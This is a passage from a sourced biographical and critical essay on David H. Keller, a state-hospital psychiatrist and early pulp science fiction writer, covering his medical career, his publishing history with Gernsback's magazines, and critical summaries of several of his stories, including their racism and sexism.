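# David H. Keller: state hospital psychiatrist and pulp science fiction writer

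## Keller's work as a physician and psychiatrist, 1903–1945

David Henry Keller (1880–1966) was an American doctor from Philadelphia who spent much of his working life as a psychiatrist in state mental hospitals and served in the army's medical corps in both world wars. From 1928 he was also one of the main writers for New York publisher Hugo Gernsback's science fiction pulps, cheap fiction magazines named for their rough wood-pulp paper. He signed nearly all his stories there "David H. Keller, M.D."

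Much of what is known about Keller's medical career comes from one friendly source, the introduction Sam Moskowitz wrote for Keller's collection *Life Everlasting* in 1947. Moskowitz, a science fiction fan and later a historian of the field, knew Keller personally and had read his unpublished autobiography, "Through the Back Door". Keller's *COSMOS* (1949), a reminiscence for a fan magazine, mentions Moskowitz among the visitors to his house. *David H. Keller*, on the website Fantastic Writers and the Great War, relies on the introduction for most of its account of his life, noting that it was published while Keller was alive and so presumably had his approval. It is probably best to treat the introduction as Keller's own account at second hand, well informed and unlikely to contain anything he minded. A carbon typescript of the autobiography survives in Syracuse University Libraries' *David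 H. Keller Papers*, so the two could in principle be compared.

### General practice and the move to Anna

Keller's medical degree, from the University of Pennsylvania in 1903, is the most firmly dated event in this account. He recorded it himself in *The Kellers of Hamilton Township* (Keller, 1922), a family history he issued in 225 copies. According to Moskowitz, he then struggled for about ten years as a "horse-and-buggy" doctor, driving out to patients in the country. In 1915 he became a Junior Physician at Anna State Hospital in Illinois, and he stayed in psychiatry from then on.

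According to the Syracuse University Libraries guide, Keller practised in Pennsylvania for fourteen years before becoming a neuropsychiatrist (the period's term for a doctor who treated both nervous and mental disorders) in 1914. This can't be right as it stands, since he would have started practising in 1900, three years before he had a degree. Fourteen years from 1903 is 1917, when he joined the army, so someone may have confused the two dates. The guide also omits Illinois from its list of his hospitals and gives two different years for one of his novels. Moskowitz's date of 1915 is better because he names the hospital and the job, and "some ten years" of earlier practice roughly fits it. A staff list from Anna would be stronger evidence.

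A state hospital was a public institution for people with mental illness, many of whom stayed for years or for life. Counties kept track of their own patients at Anna. *Wayne County Patients*, printed in the Wayne County Press in July 1903, is the superintendent's half-yearly report to the county clerk. Its table lists local patients by name, with each one's date of admission and physical and mental condition. Jeanne Delaney, who transcribed the table, understands that the county had a fixed allotment of beds at Anna and that any patients beyond that number had to go to another hospital in the Illinois system.

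State hospitals had few doctors. The Northern Hospital for the Insane (1928), in Wisconsin, listed a superintendent and three assistant physicians, one of them part-time, in its biennial report. A junior physician typically examined new arrivals, kept the case notes for his wards and treated his patients' ordinary physical illnesses. Ten years of country practice would have been decent preparation for the last of these duties. The superintendent managed a farm, a kitchen and a budget as well as patients. An assistant superintendent supervised the other staff and took charge in his absence.

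State institutions commonly had thin funding, too few staff and stretched capacity, and the First World War made these problems worse, according to Helen Diane Jesse's *Unusual Demands of this Unusual Time*, a thesis on Logansport State Hospital in Indiana between 1910 and 1920. Keller entered the field in the middle of that decade. According to Moskowitz's report of the autobiography, the work left him with a lasting memory of close contact with "the abnormal mind with its indelible background of sheer terror", a phrase that readers of his horror stories may recognise.

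### The First World War

Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *David H. Keller in the Great War* reports that Keller joined the Army Medical Corps in 1917 and became an early expert in diagnosing and treating shell shock, the wartime name for the mental breakdown of soldiers under fire. It says its author has no further information about Keller's service. Keller's own entry in his family history gives only his rank, captain.

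In the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Keller, David H, M D*, the critic John Clute counts Keller among the relatively few American science fiction writers with anything like direct experience of the war, and suggests that it may help explain the gloom of his fiction. The evidence for that experience is thin. None of these accounts names a unit, a hospital or a country, and an American army psychiatrist in 1917 or 1918 could have spent the whole war at home, examining recruits in a training camp or treating men the army had shipped back. Keller very probably treated soldiers who had broken down, but it is unclear whether he ever came near the fighting.

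### Pineville and Huey Long

By 1922 Keller was in Louisiana. In the foreword to the family history, he complained of the difficulty of writing about Pennsylvanians "at a desk in Louisiana" and thanked a stenographer from Pineville, where the state had one of its mental hospitals.

The Pineville hospital was proposed in 1902 as an asylum for Black patients only, but it opened in 1906 as a segregated hospital for both races, according to the Historic New Orleans Collection's *Hospital Banner Newsletters*. It was intended partly to relieve the prisons of Louisiana's parishes (counties), where mentally ill people had been filling the cells. It became Central Louisiana State Hospital in 1924, during Keller's time in the state, and grew to a daily average of 2,000 patients by 1940. The article *Central Louisiana State Hospital* (2020) says that it served 42 parishes in its early days and that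 patients helped to grow the food, sew the clothes and look after the grounds. The Historical Marker Database's *Central Louisiana State Hospital Cemetery* reports 2,356 people buried in the hospital's cemetery, under concrete markers that originally carried numbers and lay below the surface.

Fancyclopedia's *David H. Keller*, an entry in a reference work compiled by science fiction fans, lists him as Assistant Superintendent at Pineville until "Huey Long's reforms removed him from his position in 1928". Long was the populist politician who dominated Louisiana for the next seven years. Losing the post would be an appealing explanation for why Keller turned to writing for the pulps.

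The dates rule that version out. Long took office as governor on May 21, 1928, according to the National Governors Association's *Gov. Huey Pierce Long*. Keller's first story for Gernsback appeared in the February 1928 issue of *Amazing Stories*, so Gernsback must have accepted it by about the turn of the year, at least several months before Long took office. Losing a salary may have pushed Keller to write more for the magazines, but it can't be why he started writing for them.

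It is harder to say whether Long dismissed him, because Fancyclopedia gives no source for the statement. The story is plausible, since the hospital belonged to the state and Long was quick to put his own supporters into state jobs, a practice for which "reforms" may be a euphemism. It also fits Clute's account in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, which has Keller professionally active in Louisiana until 1928. A departure in that year therefore seems fairly certain, but confirming the reason would require a hospital report or a letter of dismissal, and nobody who repeats the story cites one.

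### Pennhurst and the private practice

According to Syracuse University Libraries, Keller worked at state hospitals in Louisiana, Tennessee and Pennsylvania until 1933, but they don't name the Tennessee hospital. If their list is in chronological order, he was there at some point between leaving Pineville and the autumn of 1930, by which time he was lecturing at Pennhurst State School in Pennsylvania.

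Pennhurst housed people with intellectual disabilities, whom doctors then called mental defectives. Keller lectured there to the attendants, the ward staff who washed, fed, dressed and watched the residents, usually with little training. The lectures, which survive as eight items in the Syracuse papers, covered the attendants' responsibilities and how they should treat the patients and approach their work. Attendants spent far more hours with the residents than any doctor could, so if Keller wanted to improve life on the wards, he had to work through them.

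By the spring of 1933 Keller was Assistant Superintendent at Pennhurst, the second-highest post there. In his *COSMOS* reminiscence he recalled being "rather preoccupied" with his duties when a letter of March 25, 1933 assigned him a chapter in a collaborative novel. He wrote this sixteen years later, but had the correspondence in front of him. "Care of mental defectives", a paper in the Syracuse collection, also dates from 1933.

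The best guess is that Keller practised privately in Stroudsburg, Pennsylvania, some time after 1933. A University of Pennsylvania catalogue note, which SNAC's *Keller, David H. (David Henry), 1880-1966* (2016) reproduces, has him practising there "briefly after retirement". That fits the rest of the evidence much better than the usual account. In Fancyclopedia's version, Keller could not live on a writer's income during the busy period that began in 1929, so he set up a small psychiatric practice at his home in Stroudsburg. Other versions place the practice in Mount Pocono, in the same county. But Keller was lecturing at Pennhurst in 1930 and helping to run it in 1933, so he had a salary and hardly needed a practice to support himself, though he could have seen a few patients on the side. A medical directory from the 1930s or 1940s would settle the address.

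### Medicine for the general reader

In 1928 Keller also began writing about medicine for general readers, with articles in *Your Body*, a popular health magazine. The Syracuse papers include a three-part introduction to psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud's method of treating mental disorders by bringing unconscious wishes and conflicts to light. The second part covered the use of dreams and the third covered the libido, Freud's name for sexual energy. Articles on the Oedipus complex (the young child's desire for one parent and jealousy of the other) and on hardening of the arteries followed in 1929. An undated paper in the same volume is titled "A psycho-analytic cure of hysteria", so Keller may have tried the method on his own patients. This would have been unusual in a crowded state hospital, since analysis takes many hours with one person.

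The Sexual Education Series was a larger project, with ten hardbound volumes published by the Roman Publishing Company of New York in 1928. They were distributed by the company of Charles Atlas, the bodybuilder who sold exercise courses by mail. The titles listed in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggest that Keller meant to cover a whole life. They include separate volumes on the sexual education of the young man and the young woman, *Love, Courtship, Marriage*, *Mother and Baby*, *The Sexual Life of Men and Women after Forty*, and *Diseases and Problems of Old Age*. One volume covers birth control and divorce, which many American publishers of the time would have refused to print. Clute finds the views in the series "mostly humane and moderately put", and is struck by the contrast with the sexual cruelty of a story Keller published only months later.

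Gernsback then hired him to edit *Sexology*, a popular magazine on sex. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives both 1933 and 1934 as the start of his editorship, and 1938 as its end. If 1933 is right, the job began in the year Keller left hospital work, which would explain how he supported himself. He also contributed to similar magazines, including *Facts of Life*, and Swarthmore College Library's *David H. Keller Collection* has eighteen issues of it from 1937 to 1939. In autumn 1937 a magazine called *The Confidant* quoted him in an article that demanded the castration of child molesters. The library's inventory records the headline and a comment somebody wrote in the margin, "Tawdry but…", but not Keller's words.

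Moskowitz put Keller's output at "all told, over seven hundred scientific articles", and he is the only source for the figure. Syracuse University Libraries name nine professional papers besides the Pennhurst lectures, and several of the nine are plainly for lay readers. If Keller wrote most of the seven hundred between 1928 and 1939, his main years in the health magazines, he was finishing more than one a week while also writing fiction and, until 1933, working at a hospital. An editor filling his own pages could manage that, but "scientific" would then cover many short popular pieces, so the number shouldn't be taken as a count of research papers.

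### The second war

Keller returned to military service at sixty. Swarthmore College Library holds four issues of *The Med-Lee*, the newsletter of his unit, the 9th Medical Battalion. The earliest is dated November 12, 1941, more than three weeks before the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Fancyclopedia, he wrote several monographs for servicemen and retired in 1945.

The documents come close to settling only one disagreement, which is over Keller's rank. Fantastic Writers and the Great War, following Moskowitz, calls him a colonel, while Syracuse University Libraries call him a lieutenant colonel. Moskowitz's introduction appeared in Keller's own 1947 book, published two years after Keller left the army. According to Swarthmore's inventory, the bibliography in that same book is headed "David H. Keller, M.D., Lieut. Col., U.S.A., Ret." The title "Colonel" probably comes from courtesy,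 since Americans address a lieutenant colonel that way. Fans did so too, and in January 1948 the Portland Science Fantasy Society's news bulletin passed on word from "Col." Keller.

According to Moskowitz, the Army Medical Corps asked Keller to organise the first school for soldiers who could not read or who spoke only a foreign language. Keller found no suitable teaching material, so he wrote a primer and a first reader with a basic English vocabulary of 370 words. Moskowitz says this was two years before Winston Churchill proposed a similar basic vocabulary for the world in his address at Harvard. Churchill spoke there in September 1943, so Keller's reader would date from 1941, which agrees with the battalion newsletter.

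The hint that Keller was ahead of his time is less convincing, because Churchill was recommending Basic English, an 850-word system that the British scholar C. K. Ogden had published in 1930. The claim that the school was the first is also doubtful. The army had already taught English to immigrant recruits around the end of the previous war, though Moskowitz may have meant the first school of the new war. Neither Syracuse nor Swarthmore lists a copy of the primer or the reader, so we have only Moskowitz's statement for the 370 words.

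## How Keller came to publish, and where

### Stories before 1928

Keller published his first known story, "Aunt Martha", in the *Bath Weekly* in 1895, when he was fourteen, eight years before he became a doctor. It appeared under the name Monk Smith. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives that year without comment, but the copy at Swarthmore College Library is undated, so the year may come from Keller's own recollection.

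Ten more stories followed between 1897 and 1902, mostly in student magazines. Judging by the titles, only one, "A Phenomenon of the Stars" (1897), might be science fiction. In the first five months of 1902, *The White Owl* printed five of his stories and four of his poems. He published the stories under three pseudonyms, Henry Cecil, Matthew Smith and Cecilia Henry, and used two of them in the March issue. Presumably he didn't want readers to notice that one medical student was writing so much of the magazine.

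No published story is known from the next twenty-five years, but Keller kept writing. Swarthmore has a volume of Henry Cecil stories written between 1903 and 1926, and three longer Henry Cecil works dated 1926. Syracuse University Libraries have typescripts of three more novels, from 1924, 1925 and 1927. The bibliographer Everett Bleiler said Keller had written thirteen novels and fifty short stories before he thought of publishing. Fewer than half of those novels can be identified from the two libraries' lists. Moskowitz saw two full shelves of unpublished work in Keller's house. The one book from this period is a volume of verse, *Songs of a Spanish Lover*, which a printer in Alexandria, Louisiana, across the river from the Pineville hospital, produced for "Henry Cecil" in 1924.

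According to Moskowitz, Keller wrote his first science fiction novel in high school in the 1890s, and by the end of 1902 he had published eleven stories. The title of *Half a Century of Writing*, his 1947 retrospective in *Fantasy Review*, also puts his start in the 1890s. The Syracuse guide is wrong to say that he began writing science fiction, fantasy and horror in the 1920s and that his first published work was "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" (*Amazing Stories*, February 1928). That story was his first in a science fiction magazine, and probably the first he was paid for, since student papers rarely paid.

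### The sale to Gernsback

Gernsback, an electrical engineer turned publisher, had started *Amazing Stories* in April 1926 as the first magazine to print only science fiction. He wanted stories in the manner of Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Edgar Allan Poe, each "a charming romance intermingled with scientific fact and prophetic vision". In practice, this meant a story built around an invention or discovery, with enough explanation to teach readers some science. He was far less demanding about plot and character.

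Few living writers could do this, so Gernsback relied heavily on reprints. The contents page of the February 1928 issue of Amazing Stories lists a Verne serial, a Wells story and an old comic serial by Gernsback. Keller, a newcomer, had about twelve pages, since his story starts on page 1048 and the next item starts on page 1060.

It is unclear how the story reached Gernsback. Swarthmore's Keller collection includes the first issue of *Amazing Stories*, published two years before he appeared in the magazine, so he may have read it from the start, though he could just as well have bought that copy later. Syracuse has two letters that Gernsback's company, Experimenter Publishing, sent Keller in 1928. These are the most likely source for what he earned.

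Gernsback had several reasons to encourage a hospital doctor of forty-seven. Clute considers Keller an ideal writer for him because Keller's stories put the concept or invention first and paid little attention to developing it plausibly. Gernsback also sold his magazines as a form of education, and in a 1929 editorial he complained about "Over-enthusiastic authors with little scientific training" who misled their readers. The "M.D." after Keller's name on the contents page showed that he had such training. Keller could also deliver quickly because he had a large stock of manuscripts, and he could write health articles for *Your Body*, another Gernsback magazine.

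According to Fancyclopedia, Keller travelled to New York in the late 1920s to meet Gernsback, who had already bought "The Revolt of the Pedestrians". Gernsback admired his writing, liked that he took on subjects beyond the usual forecasts of machines and encounters with aliens, and urged him to write more. Fancyclopedia gives no exact date or source for the meeting, but 1928 is a reasonable guess, since Gernsback printed seven of Keller's stories that year.

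Gernsback called these stories "Kelleryarns", meaning stories about ordinary people living with a new invention. According to Swarthmore College Library, he thought Keller had pioneered the type. Fantastic Fiction's *David H. Keller* instead credits the name to admiring readers. Nobody cites the issue in which it first appeared, but Gernsback is more likely to have coined it. He liked inventing words (he had earlier called the whole genre "scientifiction"), and readers could easily have picked this one up from him.

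### The break of 1929

Experimenter Publishing went bankrupt early in 1929, and Gernsback lost *Amazing Stories*. T. O'Conor Sloane succeeded him as its editor. Within months Gernsback had a new company, Stellar Publishing, and a rival magazine, *Science Wonder Stories*, whose first issue was dated June 1929. In his opening editorial, Gernsback assured readers that he still had the best of his authors. *Wonder Histories, June 1929*, a retrospective on the modern Amazing Stories website, describes Keller as one of the few familiar names in the issue. Keller contributed "The Threat of the Robot". A month later he also appeared in the first issue of Gernsback's *Air Wonder Stories*.

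Fancyclopedia lists Keller as an associate science editor of *Science Wonder Stories* from its first issue. The October 1929 masthead names eighteen associate science editors, mostly professors, with a note that they "pass upon the scientific principles of all stories". Keller is there for medicine, with "Western State Hospital" as his address. This is almost certainly the hospital of that name at Bolivar, Tennessee, and so the Tennessee post that the Syracuse guide leaves unnamed. The same issue carried the second part of his serial "The Human Termites". If the panel worked as described, the entomologist, William Wheeler of Harvard, should have reviewed the serial, but it's doubtful how much checking busy professors did for a pulp magazine.

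Gernsback also promised that the new magazine would be "clean, CLEAN from beginning to end". Two issues later he printed Keller's "The Feminine Metamorphosis", in which women turn themselves into men with extracts from severed genitals. Fantastic Writers and the Great War quotes the critic Brian Stableford, who thought the story's "coy medical jargon" might keep many readers from understanding it. That may be why Keller and Gernsback were able to publish it without trouble.

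Keller kept selling stories to *Amazing Stories* after Gernsback lost it. In July 1929 he had stories in *Science Wonder Stories*, *Air Wonder Stories* and *Amazing Stories*. Gernsback might have bought the last of these before he lost the magazine, but Keller went on appearing there for years, so Sloane was clearly buying his work too. Keller recalled that Sloane had accepted his novel "Life Everlasting" by late March 1933, but it didn't run until July and August 1934.

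### Counting the stories

Two lists together give a fair idea of Keller's output in his busiest years. Telltale Books' *David H. Keller* dates 140 titles but doesn't name the magazines. Swarthmore's inventory of his magazines is arranged by title and issue, with some gaps. In the table, a serial counts once under titles but once for every issue Swarthmore has.

| Year | Titles (Telltale Books) | *Amazing Stories* and its Quarterly, issues | Gernsback's later magazines, issues | *Weird Tales*, issues | *10 Story Book*, issues |
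|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1929 | 17 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 1930 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 1931 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1932 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1933 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1934 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1935 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 30 | 18 | 15 | 12 |

(The issues also add up to 75, but that is a coincidence.)

According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Gernsback published most of Keller's output in these years. That is true of 1928 and 1929, but for 1930 to 1935 Swarthmore has nineteen issues of *Amazing Stories* and its Quarterly and eleven of Gernsback's magazines, so Sloane seems to have bought Keller's work more steadily. Swarthmore has nothing from *Wonder Stories* between August 1931 and March 1934. Gernsback was notorious for paying his writers late, which might explain the gap. The two men can't have fallen out badly, since Gernsback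 took Keller on to edit *Sexology* at about the time the gap ended.

*Weird Tales*, the leading American magazine of horror and fantasy, took its first Keller story in July 1928, five months after his debut in *Amazing Stories*. Its editor, Farnsworth Wright, became a friend. The magazine printed several of Keller's Cornwall stories, a historical fantasy series about the Hubelaire family. By the figures in Tentaclii's *The Paradox of David H. Keller* (2023), a post on a blog about the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, there were fifteen of these stories, and only six were printed in Keller's lifetime. Keller also used the family's name himself in 1935, when he wrote to the editor of *Marvel Tales* both as Keller and as "Jacobus Hubelaire". The magazine printed both letters.

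Keller wrote as "Amy Worth" in *10 Story Book*, a risqué Chicago magazine that ran short fiction alongside photographs of women. Swarthmore has twelve issues with Amy Worth stories, from November 1929 to March 1934. Keller had good reason to keep his own name out of the magazine, since he worked in state hospitals and signed his science fiction "M.D." He evidently thought the stories worth keeping, because in 1954 he compiled a typescript volume of "Amy Worth Tales", now at Syracuse.

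Published totals for Keller's fiction vary widely, mainly because they count different things. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists at least fifty science fiction stories by 1935, and Moskowitz's figure is about the same. Donald Hassler's figure of more than sixty, in a 1991 guide to science fiction writers, includes fantasy. A reader's note on Goodreads' *David H. Keller (1880-1966)* gives slightly over a hundred short stories and at least nine novels. For 1928 alone, Fantastic Writers and the Great War credits Keller with seven more stories in Gernsback's magazines after the first, but seven seems to be the total for the year.

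Telltale Books lists 140 titles, but eleven date from after Keller's death, ten are novels, and one story appears twice under slightly different titles, which leaves about 118 short stories. The list omits the eleven early stories and three that appeared under the name Amy Worth in *10 Story Book*, in October 1931 and in January and September 1932. Keller therefore probably published about 130 short stories in his lifetime, of which perhaps half were science fiction.

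### Books and small presses

The first of Keller's stories to be published on its own was *The Thought Projector* (1929), part of a pamphlet series from Gernsback's Stellar Publishing. More pamphlets followed in the 1930s, most of them published by fans with access to a printer. One of these, *Men of Avalon* (1934), also contained a story by Clark Ashton Smith, a much admired *Weird Tales* writer.

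Simon and Schuster of New York published *The Devil and the Doctor* in 1940. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, it was one of the first novels by a recognised pulp science fiction writer to come from a trade publisher. Part of it was already fourteen years old. Syracuse's typescript of the first version is titled "The Stone Fence", and Swarthmore has a "Stone Fence" by Henry Cecil from 1926 and a "Part Two" from 1939. Keller probably joined the two. *The Sign of the Burning Hart*, first published in France in 1938, also goes back to a typescript of 1924. Clute is therefore very likely right to suspect that Keller drew on old manuscripts in his prolific years, though the clearest examples come from later.

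No other big publisher followed. After the Second World War, fans began setting up small presses to put magazine science fiction into hard covers, and Keller's next books came from them:

- *Life Everlasting and Other Tales of Science, Fantasy and Horror* (Avalon Company, Newark, 1947), which Moskowitz selected with another fan, Will Sykora
- *The Solitary Hunters; and The Abyss* (New Era Publishers, Philadelphia, 1948), two short novels in one volume
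- an enlarged edition of *The Sign of the Burning Hart* (National Fantasy Fan Federation, Ann Arbor, 1948)
- *The Eternal Conflict* (1949), *The Homunculus* (1949) and *The Lady Decides* (1950), all novels from Prime Press of Philadelphia

These books did not sell well. Robert Weinberg, a historian of the pulps, wrote in 1983 that Avalon, New Era and the Federation's press all folded after trying to publish and sell a book by Keller. The Federation itself, a fan club, was still issuing a membership roster in 1960. Keller was not solely to blame, since a press that starts with one title and very little money can fail with almost any author. But three failures in two years suggest that his readers from the early 1930s were no longer buying his books. Prime Press went ahead regardless, and in October 1949 Keller was exchanging drafts of an advertisement for *The Eternal Conflict* with the firm.

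Keller had better luck with Arkham House, the Wisconsin press that August Derleth and Donald Wandrei had founded to publish Lovecraft. According to Weinberg, a "generous loan" from Keller saved it from bankruptcy. Tentaclii also says that Keller kept Arkham House in business, and that he was well off from his medical work, but gives no source. Neither account gives the date or amount of the loan. Keller and Derleth exchanged about 120 letters between 1947 and 1949, which are now at Swarthmore. If the loan dates from those years, the letters should mention it.

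In 1952 Arkham House published *Tales from Underwood*, Keller's own choice of his best stories, in an edition of 3,500 copies. He named it after his house in Stroudsburg. The New York firm of Pellegrini and Cudahy issued it on Arkham's behalf. Keller was an obvious candidate for Arkham House because he had appeared in some two dozen issues of *Weird Tales*, and Derleth published many of that magazine's writers who had never lent him money. The book was therefore not necessarily a return for Keller's loan, though that motive is plausible because Derleth had not been much of an admirer. He once called "Men of Avalon" "mawkish", and his own magazine had given *Life Everlasting* a tepid review in 1948.

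## Five stories in detail

In four of these stories people depend on machines for things they once did themselves, such as walking, minding a baby or playing football. The fifth, a horror story about a child, a cellar and bad medical advice, involves no machines.

### "The Revolt of the Pedestrians" (February 1928)

Keller's first story for Gernsback opens on a country road, where a car doing sixty miles an hour kills a woman walking from Ohio to Arkansas with her small son. The lady in the car complains about the jolt. Her chauffeur explains that the only safe way to hit a pedestrian at that speed is to hit him hard. The lady's daughter, who turns eight that day, asks whether pedestrians feel pain as motorists do, and her mother says of course not.

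The law reached this point by stages. Legislators barred walkers from certain roads, then from all of them. Next they took away a walker's right to sue after an accident, made walking on a highway a felony, and let motorists kill anyone they caught doing it. Now a senator from New York proposes the Pedestrian Extermination Act, which would have each state's police kill the ten thousand or so walkers who remain. He proudly reports that his own state has none left. A car has just killed the last one, a man over ninety on his way to his wife's grave.

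The motorists can't walk. They use small cars indoors, with ramps instead of stairs, and over the centuries their legs have withered. Keller adds that they hardly sweat because they never work with their muscles, so poisons build up in their bodies. In a note in Amazing Stories, the editor promised "excellent science" and told doubters to ask their doctor about too much riding in cars. But although unused legs do waste, children don't inherit the wasting, and by 1928 most geneticists had given up the idea that they could.

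A century after the Act, about two hundred pedestrians survive in a hidden valley in the Ozark Mountains. Their leader is Abraham Miller, great-grandson of the boy on the road. William Heisler, the richest man in New York, has a daughter, Margaretta, who insists on walking. An old professor finds the reason in the Heislers' family history, which shows that one of them had married a Miller. The book traces the family to an "Abraham Miller of Hamilton Township", evidently a playful reference to Keller's own research, since he had written about the Kellers of Hamilton Township in 1922.

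Miller invites twelve leaders of industry, including Heisler, to an office on a hundredth floor. Each descends from a senator who voted for the Act. Miller asks them to let his people walk in safety. Heisler won't give an opinion, and the other eleven refuse. At Miller's signal, electricians in the valley release a force that stops engines, electricity and guns everywhere. The pedestrians don't know how to undo it. Muscles, bows and watch springs still work, and Miller expects water mills to work too.

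Twenty million New Yorkers are stuck. On the second day they begin to crawl towards the bridges at less than a mile an hour, and they pile up there in layers until the people on top fall into the river. Miller can hear the city from the window. "We were justified," he tells Heisler, "but it makes me sick." He sets out on foot to find Margaretta and meets her on the road as she leads the professor on a horse. A hundred years later, a father shows his son a family of automobilists in a museum. The scene mirrors an earlier one, in which a motorist showed his son a family of pedestrians in a glass case.

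Keller blames the motorists' craving for speed and their dependence on machines more than the car itself. The pedestrians own a few cars and train spies to drive them. They are also less gentle than their taste for tennis and swimming suggests. Miller remarks that when a child in the colony grows up "abnormal", it disappears. The motorists have ended crime by sterilising two per cent of the population. Keller spent his days among patients whom both societies would have got rid of, and it is hard to tell whether he meant readers to be appalled by Miller's remark or to agree with it.

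In the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Clute suggests that this may be the most remarkable story Keller wrote for Gernsback and calls it certainly one of the strangest. He counts it among the few science fiction stories before about 1970 to treat the growth of car culture as a nightmare. In one strange episode, a young male spy disguised as a stenographer falls in love with a legless woman who takes him for another woman. When he tells her the truth, she bites through the veins of his neck. Keller's narrator calls both of them sick.

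*Amazing Histories, February 1928*, a retrospective on the modern *Amazing Stories* website, calls the story "a Swiftian satire", which fits the senator's speech and the lady in the car well. It also draws a parallel with the American government's persecution of Native Americans, but complains that the Natives of Keller's future live in wigwams and kill intruders. This is a misreading, because the killing belongs to the Revolutionary ancestor's time and the wigwam is a museum exhibit. Father and son pass it just before they reach the automobilists, which, if anything, strengthens the parallel.

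### "The Psychophonic Nurse" (November 1928)

The second story is set in a Kansas household. Susanna Teeple writes for a business magazine and has a three-week-old baby who takes up seven hours of her day. She has counted 110 interruptions in twenty-four hours. Her husband, an inventor with a factory, goes to New York and comes back with a mechanical nurse.

Keller explains the machine with some care in Amazing Stories (1928). It runs on house current through a long cord and responds to spoken numbers. One means feed the baby, seven means change her and twelve means bathe her. A phonograph with a clock calls out the numbers through the day, so nobody has to be there. When the nappy gets wet, a copper wire in it sets off a signal, and when the baby cries, the machine picks her up and rocks her. Everything has to be in exactly the right place, including the baby, who learns to roll back to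 the middle of the crib.

The one serious fault makes a good joke. Mrs. Teeple finds that the nurse has changed the baby twenty-seven times in a day and suspects kidney disease, but the baby is learning to talk and has picked up "seven" from the phonograph.

Meanwhile, the father has been switching the nurse off at night so he can look after his daughter himself. He builds a male machine, Jim Henry, dresses it in his old suit and has it push the pram down a country lane every evening. He waits behind some willows, disconnects Jim Henry and takes its place. The neighbours compliment Mrs. Teeple on her husband, and she smiles, thinking they have seen the machine.

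In November a blizzard catches the father and child on the lane. He wraps the baby in his coat and lies down in the snow with her between himself and Jim Henry. Both survive, but he gets pneumonia, and in his delirium he tells his wife everything. She gets rid of the nurse and the servant, puts away her typewriter and bakes a cake.

The story plainly implies that a mother belongs at home with her child, and that a mother who would rather write is vain and cold. The father has a full-time job too, but nobody suggests that he give it up. Mrs. Teeple has earned five thousand dollars from a single article, yet Keller treats her career as a kind of illness from which she recovers. He makes the father the tender parent, which was unusual, but draws no conclusion from this about who might stay at home.

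The racism is just as plain. Teeple has the machine built to look like a fat Black woman and calls it "Black Mammy", because a Black nurse brought him up and he wants the same for his daughter. The mammy was a stock figure of white Southern nostalgia, a servant (originally a slave) devoted to somebody else's children. Keller turns this figure into a literal possession that needs no food, sleep or wages. No character objects, and nothing in the story suggests that Keller saw anything wrong with it.

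Keller also satirizes the psychologist John B. Watson, whose 1928 book *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* warned parents against kissing and cuddling their children. In the story, Watson writes to Mrs. Teeple that her experience proves him right and asks her for a chapter. Keller's criticism of Watson, at least, was reasonable. The baby thrives on the affection her father gives her in secret.

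*Hugo's Robots*, a survey of the robot stories in Gernsback's magazines, dismisses the story as "tedious and wrong-minded" and more about Keller's views on women and work than about robots. "Wrong-minded" is fair, but "tedious" seems harsh given details like the twenty-seven nappies. Television producers evidently thought the story worth using, since *Pepsi-Cola Playhouse* adapted it in 1954 with Lee Marvin as the father.

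Halfway through, Keller breaks off to imagine what else such machines could do. A writer named Henry Cecil (Keller's old pseudonym), who has "taken the place of Wells", predicts factories that run day and night, a one-hour working day and luxuries for everyone. Clergymen demand that the machines have Sundays off. Keller returned to the subject seven months later with a much gloomier view.

### "The Threat of the Robot" (June 1929)

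Ed Ball, a former football player, returns to New York after twenty years of exploring and goes to a university match, where he watches a team of robots thrash the human players. (In Keller's stories a robot is a man-shaped machine that carries out set or remotely controlled actions.) The stands are almost empty. Crowds of a hundred thousand used to jam the roads with their cars, so people now watch at home and pay for each broadcast. The theatre owners bought the television patents before television could ruin them.

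An engineer named Drach tells Ball how robots came into the game. He built the first one as a training aid, to snap the ball back and charge the line when someone shouted a signal. Radio control later allowed more complicated play. Human players grew reluctant to face the machines, and the television audience didn't much mind whether it was watching humans or robots. When Ball objects that mankind has lost something, Drach answers that this is a machine age and that "The pedestrian as a race is doomed", a line that regular readers may have recognised. Ball also meets a robot traffic policeman that works by a beam of light, and turns down the gift of a female robot that can dance, smoke and talk slang.

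The retrospective on the modern Amazing Stories website traces these robots to Televox, which Roy J. Wensley built in 1927. Televox was a remote switch that operated electrical equipment in response to sounds sent down a telephone line. Its maker, Westinghouse, gave it a flat cut-out body for publicity, and this showmanship led much of the public to think the company had made a mechanical man.

The link is well founded, but it is closer in the earlier story, where the psychophonic nurse obeys sounds and Teeple buys it from the "Eastinghouse Electric Company". In the later story, Drach says that the first robot came to New York from London in January 1929 and could walk and make a speech. That sounds more like Eric, an English exhibition robot that could stand up, bow and deliver an address, and that visited New York early that year. Keller probably had both machines in mind.

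Neither Televox nor Eric could think, and Keller didn't suggest that later robots would. *Hugo’s Robots* also points out that the robots in this story aren't intelligent and that the threat they pose is to society. Keller shows that threat in a nightmare Ball has. Robots sell subway tickets, dig ditches, put up skyscrapers and keep the books in large offices. The unemployed lose their pleasures first, then their comforts, and then necessities. They march to demand jobs, and robot policemen keep order with mechanical batons. One of them clubs a woman with a baby in her arms. Ball catches the baby, hits the robot and goes down under a dozen others, shouting, "You are killing civilization instead of the man."

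This dream is striking because it appeared some months before the stock market crash of October 1929. In Ball's waking life, though, the damage is mostly to sport and companionship. When he finally confronts the owners of the technology, his main charge is that home entertainment has made people selfish and solitary.

By then Ball has used his fortune to buy his way into football and broadcasting, and has trained a human team that beats the robots. He has also paid an inventor, Scherer, to build a device that blocks the waves on which radio, television and robots all depend. Scherer presses its button and everything stops. Ball then tells the companies that the waves will be back the next day, but that a group of "humanitarians" he employs will watch how the companies use them. If the group disapproves, it will give a warning, and then Scherer will press the button again.

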